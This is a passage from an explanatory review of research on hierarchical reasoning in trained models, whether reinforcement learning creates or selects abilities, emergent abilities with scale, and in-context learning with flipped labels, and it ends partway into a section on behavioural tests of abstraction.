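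Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use this representation to steer the model. They froze its weights and trained one matrix $U^{(g)}$ for each subgoal $g$, this time with labels. The matrix changes the residual stream $e_t$ at one layer:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U^{(g)} e_t$$

While the researchers applied the matrix for "4 then 5", the model went to those colours, wherever they were. The researchers then switched on the matrices in the order 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3. This task is twice as long as any in training, and none of its transitions, such as 2-3 directly after 0-1, occurs in a training task. The model still completed the sequence with a high success rate, and the same method worked for the robot. The matrices therefore control something that the model can reuse in new combinations.

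Steering worked best in the middle layers, although probes could still decode the subgoal in the last layers. Presumably the later layers have already begun to turn the subgoal into a particular move, so changing it there is too late.

### Finding the switches without labels

In that experiment, people decided when each subgoal should end. To do without them, the researchers added a second network, the metacontroller. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde{z}_t$, and a switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to accept:

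$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

A decoder turns $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, which steers the frozen model as before. The system keeps the old code when $\beta_t$ is 0 and replaces it with the new code when $\beta_t$ is 1.

The metacontroller is trained to help the model predict the recorded actions. During training it receives the whole recording, including the future, so it can propose the right code before the agent's moves have revealed the subgoal. The loss also penalizes the information in each proposal, measured by how far the proposal's distribution departs from random noise. When the switch is closed, the proposal has no effect, so it can be pure noise and incur no penalty. Holding one code for a long time therefore incurs a smaller penalty than repeatedly sending new ones.

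After training, the switch was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it opened when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. The loss did not directly penalise switching. The openings matched the subgoal changes almost perfectly, even for the robot, whose observations and movements are continuous.

The result depended on freezing the original model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again. Earlier methods of learning routines often fail similarly, by settling on useless routines. So the metacontroller seems to find the boundaries because the pretrained model already represents the subgoals in a convenient form.

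The codes are less reliable than the timing. The researchers took codes that had been active when the robot reached a given colour and forced them on partway through other episodes with different layouts. The robot then reached that colour 36 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent without the code. For a transition that never occurred in the recordings, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

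### Choosing subgoals instead of moves

The final experiment gave the model a reward of 1 for completing the whole new sequence and nothing otherwise. Kobayashi and colleagues first tried ordinary fine-tuning with a version of GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. It compares each attempt's reward with the batch average and makes the actions in better attempts more probable. The pretrained model completed the task about once in a million attempts, so with batches of 1,024 attempts, only about one batch in a thousand would contain a success. In the other batches every reward is zero, so no attempt is better than average and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

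"Internal RL" instead trains a small new network to choose the codes. The metacontroller's switch determines when each choice ends, and the frozen model produces the moves. Picking six subgoals at random from four, without immediate repeats, gives $4\times 3^5 = 972$ possible sequences. If every subgoal worked perfectly, random choice would succeed about once in a thousand attempts rather than once in a million. Internal RL reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot task, while ordinary fine-tuning and an earlier hierarchical method, CompILE, failed to do so within a million episodes. The robot scores are relative to the expert that produced the recordings, which completed this task 70 per cent of the time.

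Better exploration was only part of the reason. A version that chose a new code at every step also succeeded fairly often at first, but it never improved. With dozens of choices per episode, it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which ones were good.

Training the base model to predict actions gave it a representation of subgoals and the ability to reach them. The added networks kept one subgoal in place, signaled when to stop, and selected what to do next. Without them, the base model mostly reproduced the subgoal orders it had seen. Its representation may also be closer to a continually updated guess about what someone else is doing than to a goal of its own, since the researchers had to apply the matrix at every step to keep the model on course.

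The data also made the discovery easier because every recording consisted of the same few subgoals with clean boundaries. The metacontroller needed better demonstrations than the base model did. Kobayashi and colleagues are cautious about how far internal RL's advantage will carry over to larger models and less artificial tasks.

### Planning phrases in reasoning models

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the slot-machine experiments, make a similar claim about language models in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. During training, a model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. They argue that the model first becomes reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic and then improves mainly by exploring strategies.

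To measure this, they collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Words inside these phrases count as planning, and all others count as execution. The idea is that a phrase such as "let's consider another case" is useful for many problems, whereas a particular calculation is not.

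Early in training, the models they tracked became more certain of their execution words. After that, the variety of planning phrases rose, along with accuracy and the length of the answers. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its use over more phrases:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of phrase $i$. Four phrases used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits. If one makes up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the entropy is about 1.4 bits.

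The labels probably don't identify planning. Any stock phrase appears frequently across solutions, and the published list includes "but", "so", "now" and "okay". Those single words also can't have come from a search for phrases of three to five words. Wang and colleagues got the same curves after removing 30 per cent of the list at random, so the result doesn't depend on a few entries, but the entries may still have nothing to do with strategy. A model that writes longer answers and checks them more often could well produce a greater variety of such phrases without planning any better.

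The two phases aren't universal either. Four of the eight models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the stronger ones, skipped the first phase or passed through it very quickly. Llama-3.1-8B went through the first phase but never reached the second, and its performance stagnated and then declined.

As separate evidence, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort wrong answers by cause. Strategy errors fell more than other errors in every model they examined this way. For Qwen2.5-7B, the other errors didn't fall at all, which fits poorly with an early phase of mastering routine steps. They suggest that the model did become more reliable but still failed because its strategy was wrong.

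### HICRA

From this analysis they developed HICRA, short for Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment, which gives planning words more weight in training. In GRPO, every word of an answer gets the same advantage $A$, the answer's reward minus the average reward for that question. HICRA changes it for planning words only:

$$A_{\text{planning}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. HICRA raises the advantage of planning words from 0.75 to 0.90 in a correct answer and from $-0.25$ to $-0.20$ in a wrong one.

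HICRA usually improved on GRPO, but not always. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Olympiad | 72.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Math500 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

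AIME, a school mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so 4.6 points is between one and two problems, though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another training recipe, doesn't single out planning words, but on Qwen2.5-7B it matched HICRA on four of six tests and beat it on one.

The formula always adds a positive amount, so it favours planning phrases even when they are equally common in right and wrong answers. In the example above, the eight ordinary advantages add up to zero, while HICRA's add up to 0.6. The gains could therefore come from training the model to write "wait" and "but" more often in general, which may make it check its work. Wang and colleagues showed that encouraging variety in all words doesn't help consistently, but to credit planning, one would also have to compare HICRA with the same boost for equally common phrases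 that play no part in strategy.

Wang and colleagues say that the model inherits this hierarchy from the human-written solutions in its training text, and that rewards lead the model to rediscover and use it. So even if the labels are right, reinforcement learning didn't create the hierarchy from nothing. And because the labels apply to written words, they can't show whether the network contains a separate representation of the goal that controls the steps.

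### Creating abilities or selecting them

If reinforcement learning only brings out strategies that a model already has, it isn't the source of hierarchical reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

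$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve each of two problems 5 per cent of the time and, after training, solve one 90 per cent of the time and never solve the other. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses don't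 explain the result. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model improved results at every number of attempts.

They concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do, but said this might not hold for reinforcement learning in general, because the models they tested may have explored too little and didn't interact with an environment over many turns. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

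Studies of factual recall support their view. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning made correct answers to trivia questions much easier to get, but the advantage over the original model shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Rewards can hardly teach a model facts it has never read, so the natural explanation is that training selected answers the model could already produce.

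Results for agents that use tools suggest the opposite. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of turns the agent could take. They found that training extended what an agent could do on tasks that required combining several pieces of retrieved information. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used what it found, not from better searches. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent learned to solve questions that its original model had failed 16 times out of 16. This is weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would still have a 72 per cent chance of failing all 16 attempts.

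### Better sequences without better steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole tasks and on single steps, before and after training. The trained agents solved more tasks at every number of attempts tested. But when the researchers put both versions in the same situation and scored only the next action, the trained version did better in 46.8 per cent of situations in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in FrozenLake, a grid navigation game.

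The trained version's advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3 per cent of programming situations and 65.7 per cent of FrozenLake ones. From such positions, it finished FrozenLake 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.6 per cent for the original. Most of the advantage disappeared when only a few turns were available, leaving little time to recover.

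An agent that returns to its task after an error may have a goal separate from its steps, or it may have learned only a few habits for common errors, such as rereading a failed test. Zhu and colleagues didn't look for a representation of the goal inside the model, so their experiment doesn't show which is true.

Their analysis of probabilities does help with the wider dispute. The original model assigned the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but successful sequences as a whole were far more probable under the trained model, because small differences at each step compound. If a task takes 30 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. Training that made this improvement could be described as selecting steps the model could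 already take, or as creating an ability to do the task. Measured by pass@k, the ability would count as new at 1,024 attempts, but not if k were large enough. The grid model of Kobayashi and colleagues, with one success in a million attempts, is a similar case.

### When rewards teach new combinations

Rewarding a model for using skills separately may not teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two together. Training on combinations works better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part ones from 40 to 69 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate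 skills.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must already know how to combine skills before reinforcement learning can teach it new combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning taught models to compose functions they had learned one at a time. However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that prior examples of combination mattered in arithmetic over finite fields, which are number systems with a limited set of values. Reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen examples of two-part problems, but models that knew the same operations and had seen no combined examples didn't improve at all.

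Both results could be true if the outcome depends on how often a model produces the right combination before training. Rewards can reinforce chaining two operations if the model does it even occasionally, but they can't strengthen something the model never tries, which is also why ordinary fine-tuning failed on the grid. Comparing the initial success rates in the two experiments would test this directly.

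Such practice can teach a model more than how to produce longer chains. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree. For example, $(3+5)\times(10-2)$ gives a balanced tree, while $3+(5\times(10-2))$ gives one that is heavier on the right. After training by reinforcement learning alone, models solved problems with more numbers than before and used tree shapes they hadn't seen in training, which suggests that they were reusing parts of solutions. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, uneven ones, and they continued to struggle with right-heavy trees.

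## Does scale cause these abilities?

Larger models did better in many of the experiments described so far. For example, they were more likely to choose "an" before "accountant", and they gained more from each example in a prompt. These results do not establish that scale causes such abilities, because large models usually differ from small ones in more than size. A sudden rise in a test score also need not come from a sudden change in the model.

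### Parameters, data, compute and loss

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model, the number of tokens it trains on, or the amount of computation that training takes. As a rule of thumb, a transformer needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computation $C$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about $2.3\times 10^{22}$ operations. The same amount of computation could train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text.

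People sometimes use a fourth quantity, the loss, to measure scale. Developers don't choose the loss directly. It falls when they add parameters or data, and also when they improve the architecture or training procedure.

These quantities are hard to separate in most families of models because developers often train every model in a family on the same number of tokens, so parameters and computation rise together. Comparing two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, is more informative because they took similar amounts of computation to train, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Both scored well above chance on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, so a model did not need 280 billion parameters to do this at the time.

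### Reports of sudden abilities

The narrow sense of "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected tasks on which models scored close to chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models got almost nothing right below 13 billion parameters. On three-digit addition, accuracy was 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion, according to figures that Berti and colleagues take from a study by Ganguli and others.

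The same ability appeared at different sizes in different model families. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters to solve the same arithmetic problems that GPT-3 could solve with 13 billion. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, did better with 62 billion parameters and less computation. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from more multilingual text and computer code, or from splitting numbers into separate digits, but nobody had tested these differences one at a time.

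In another case, a model did seem to fail because it was too small. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested. But PaLM also had different training data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

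### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model improves steadily and gets each token right with probability $p$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

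This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is only approximately true. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the average number of errors per answer falls from five to two, and the score rises by 11 points. The score rises by 55 points between the last two rows, even though the average falls by less than one error. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, in which case a plot would show no ability.

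Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of score can make abilities seem to emerge suddenly, using GPT-3 models of four sizes. With exact scoring, multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact scoring. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. In image networks, they produced artificial "emergent abilities" just by choosing a suitable score.

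Berti and colleagues find this argument less convincing than it looks. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting wrong tokens is a doubtful measure of arithmetic. The plots that show smooth improvement under exact scoring use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10 to 100 per cent looks no bigger than one from 1 to 10 per cent. They add that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, showed jumps even with scores that give partial credit.

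The choice of score also depends on what one wants to know. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use an answer with nine of ten digits right, so for that person the ability does appear quickly as models grow. The calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that this can happen without a sudden change inside the model, and that one could have predicted it from accuracy per token, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes.

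### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remained under smoother scoring, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't cause all of them. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture, and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions.

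Models with the same loss did about equally well on each test, whatever their size. A small model matched a larger one that had trained for less time. The same held for 28 more models with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in the two languages, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

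For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two smooth scores. The probability that a model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, is more complicated. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better, and it did improve before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets

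$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3\times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

whereas a model that picks an option at random and is certain of it gets 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Before the threshold, the models in this study did no better than 0.75.

A threshold in loss also explains why there would appear to be one in size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters roughly as

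$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size would remove. If an ability appears once the loss is below $\eta$, the model needs at least $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$ parameters. More training data lowers $L_\infty$ and so reduces the size required. If $\alpha$ were one third, doubling the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$ would make the required model eight times smaller.

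The value of 2.2 has no meaning outside this study, since loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens. Loss is also an average over all the training text, so models with similar losses can still differ in a particular ability. In the grammar experiments, networks with indistinguishable losses followed opposite rules, and in the image-labelling experiments, in-context learning faded while the loss kept falling. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Elhady and others in which two language models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do after a change in the data.

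### Same size, different outcomes

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which hides how much the results depend on chance. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers of each size, differing only in random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that mostly couldn't.

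Suppose that the models in the successful group score 90 per cent and the rest score 10. If two models in ten succeed, the average is

$$0.2\times 90 + 0.8\times 10 = 26$$

and if eight in ten succeed, it is

$$0.8\times 90 + 0.2\times 10 = 74$$

No model scores near 26 or 74. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump from 10 to 90, even if the chance of success rose gradually with size. With different seeds, the jump might appear at a smaller or larger size. In the experiments, the most common score jumped at one size, while the share of successful models grew more steadily.

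Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had produced the two groups of models. They replaced exact accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly if the model does, and the two groups remained. So individual models did differ in kind, as advocates of emergence would expect. But the size at which one series of models improves is a poor guide to the size an ability requires. The first successful models had three layers, well below the size at which most models succeeded. No amount of extra width was enough for one-layer models, even though they added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly.

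Training hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the data was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they didn't answer with one of the options. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all 80 scored at least about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The larger model reached this level in every run with 10 per cent MMLU data.

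"Success" here mostly means learning to answer in the right format, a modest ability. The comparison is still useful because more MMLU data had much the same effect as a larger model. The models' loss on their training text formed a single smooth cluster, so the split among the 80 runs was not visible in the loss.

### When an ability arrives during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model acquires an ability and what changes inside it. The study used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Pythia models of different sizes are trained on the same data, so they are better suited than most models to isolating the effect of size.

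The tasks included finishing a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out who received something. In the last of these, if Mary and John are together and John gives away a drink, the next name should be Mary. The researchers counted a task as solved when the correct token became the model's most probable next token.

On the sequence task, all ten models succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some smaller ones still failed at the end of training. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, but models of the same size could differ widely. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a smooth measure and the answer was a single token, so the scoring argument doesn't explain these jumps.

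Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved a task with the one just before it to find out what had changed. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, then made a head in the earlier model use the later pattern. The earlier model still supplied its own values, so the patch changed which positions the head attended to but not the information at those positions. Patching the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the difference in probability between the two checkpoints.

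No single attention head was enough. On the sequence task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. These are the two parts of an induction circuit. In the Mary and John example, a head that had already given much of its attention to "John" moved most of that attention to "Mary".

This is good causal evidence that the attention patterns were the last missing part. It doesn't show how long the rest of the network had been in place, because the two checkpoints are close together in training. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery.

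Even a single model could become able to solve different prompts for one task at different times. In the largest Pythia model tested, the sets of 16 heads for two such prompts shared about six heads, several times more than expected by chance. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would combine many of these separate jumps, so its average could rise quite smoothly. This agrees with a theory by Michaud and others, in which the steady fall in a language model's loss is the combined effect of learning many small skills, each abruptly.

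### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also used artificial data whose ideal pattern they knew. In one task, a network reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1.

A network that uses only two of the three correct bits does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore has no partial success to build on. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and the loss barely moves until some heads come close to the right combination. In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly each time the network found the inputs for one more output bit.

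The number of combinations would also explain which patterns were hardest. There are 16 ways to choose one bit from 16 and only one way to choose all of them, and networks easily learned patterns in which each output depended on one bit or all 16. They struggled most when each output depended on about eight bits, which can be chosen in 12,870 ways. With 32 input bits, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32.

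Longer inputs delay learning even when the pattern is simple. In a second task, each cell in a row depended only on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the network had to infer the rule from earlier rows. Longer rows made the initial period without progress much longer, and with 512 cells per row the networks learned nothing in 10,000 steps. An untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, so a relevant token among a thousand earlier ones receives about a thousandth of the total and has little influence on the output. When the researchers artificially raised the attention scores at the right positions, the period without progress shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

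They suspect that larger models learn such patterns sooner because each head searches separately. As a simple illustration, if every head has a 5 per cent chance of finding a pattern within a given time, the chance that at least one of $H$ heads finds it is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{H}$$

which is 34 per cent for 8 heads and 81 per cent for 32. Each model either finds the pattern or doesn't, while the chance of success rises gradually with size, much as Zhao and colleagues observed. Real heads share training signals and often have to work together, so the true relation must be more complicated.

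On the artificial tasks, the effect of scale also depended on which part of the model grew. More attention heads helped on both tasks. More layers helped with the rows of cells when there were several possible rules, but a single layer worked best on the task with bits, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in the time allowed. MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design that learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of using attention, learned the task with bits about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the rows of cells.

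It is uncertain how far this carries over to capable models. The Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. In the artificial data, the relevant positions are fixed or depend only on the current position, whereas an induction head has to find them by their content.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

Some abilities that supposedly appear with scale involve in-context learning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which every label was wrong, with good film reviews marked "negative" and bad ones "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50 per cent.

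When the labels in the examples were flipped, small models lost little accuracy on average across several tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have given 9.7. PaLM models fell to as low as 31 per cent. Another test replaced the ordinary labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", whose meaning a model can infer only from the examples. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones in this test, and on some tasks only PaLM with 540 billion parameters did better than chance.

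The results of Jerry Wei and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that the ability to override a word's usual meaning emerges with scale. With flipped labels, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50 per cent. They therefore classed all the GPT-3 models as "small" based on their behaviour, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Instruction training also mattered, since PaLM models that had received it were better at learning meaningless labels but no longer fell below chance with flipped ones.

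*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models were no better at recognising a familiar task from a prompt, but were better at learning new pairings of inputs with labels. This helps explain why randomising the labels had little effect in Min and colleagues' experiment. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated that experiment with more examples and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. This time, random labels clearly reduced performance in most cases, especially for larger models.

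Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task no model could have seen before. Models learned it from examples, and larger models learned it better. But when the examples used labels in ways that contradicted their usual meaning, performance stopped improving before the models fully adopted the new meaning, and extra instructions didn't solve this.

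Smaller recent models still seem to follow flipped labels only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5 per cent of sentences from film reviews correctly after eight examples with the right labels and 47.4 per cent after eight with flipped ones. With flipped examples, it no longer consistently used the labels' usual meanings, but it didn't reliably reverse them either. The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate", was exactly zero, but this adds no evidence because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

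*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what changes with size. It examines how models with three to four billion parameters learn labels such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads in the middle layers store information about each example's class at the position of its label. Heads in later layers then find the examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. Other heads suppress the most recent label, which would otherwise have too much influence.

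Gao and Gao found the same parts in models of one family from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The preference for the flipped label grew over this range, as did the suppressing heads' influence on the ordinary meaning of the words. So even the smallest model in this family has the parts needed to learn a new label, and size affects how well they compete with what the model already associates with the word.

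Following the labels in a prompt more closely may not always be an improvement. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from a theoretical model that small models concentrate on the most important features of the data, while larger models cover more features and so are more easily affected by noise. A model that follows deliberately flipped labels will also be more likely to follow labels that are wrong by accident.

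### What size changes and what it doesn't

The best-supported effect of size is that larger networks are more likely to learn something that already helps on the training data, and they learn it sooner. In the Pythia models, where little else varied, larger networks learned to copy and to identify the right name sooner and in more of the runs. Size can also be a strict requirement. The one-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, although the minimum size needed was far below the size at which most runs succeeded.

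Size has less effect on which of several possible rules a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to form questions on data in which 90 per cent of the statements favoured the tree rule. With three layers, most networks scored around 70 per cent on the unfamiliar sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they consistently moved the wrong word. Changing the data had a more direct effect on which rule the networks learned. Average accuracy went from near 0 to about 80 per cent as the share of statements favouring the tree rule rose to 10 per cent. Similarly, in earlier experiments, centre-embedded sentences taught networks the tree rule, and the number of different training tasks determined whether networks memorised or generalised.

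The proportion of relevant data can also have a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Gu and others mixed a small set of invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model learned almost none of the biographies unless they exceeded a certain proportion of the mix, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change at that threshold was still sharp when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it lowers the loss most, so it learns common patterns in the web text instead of rare facts. A larger model has room for both, so adding either parameters or relevant data can produce the same ability.

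Thresholds measured in one family of models are a poor guide to another. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed several thousand public models and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Sharp transitions could still occur within each family, because if every family improves suddenly but at a different size, the combined curve will be gradual.

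The separate effects of size, data and chance are mostly unknown for the largest models. Measuring them would require training many copies of the same model with different seeds, and then again with different data. Each run at that size is so expensive that a scaling curve usually has one model per point. A jump between two points could therefore come from size, data or chance.

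## What can tests of behaviour show about abstraction?

Even when researchers know why a score rose, they may not know how the model reaches its answers. Outsiders can't look inside most of the leading models, so they can judge only from the answers whether a model applies a general rule or a collection of shortcuts. The usual method is to alter a familiar problem so that a shortcut would give the wrong answer but the rule would still give the right one, as in the question-formation test.

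### Why a high score is ambiguous

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was reacting to small movements people made when it reached the right number, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cites the horse as a warning in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain how they solve a task, so psychologists vary one feature of the task at a time and watch what changes.

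A language model can also answer correctly without using the rule being tested. Its training text may have included the test question or a similar one, or a shortcut may work on most of the items. Some tests are so easy that a model using a shortcut could score as well as one using the rule.

Bayes' rule makes the problem precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{shortcut})}$$

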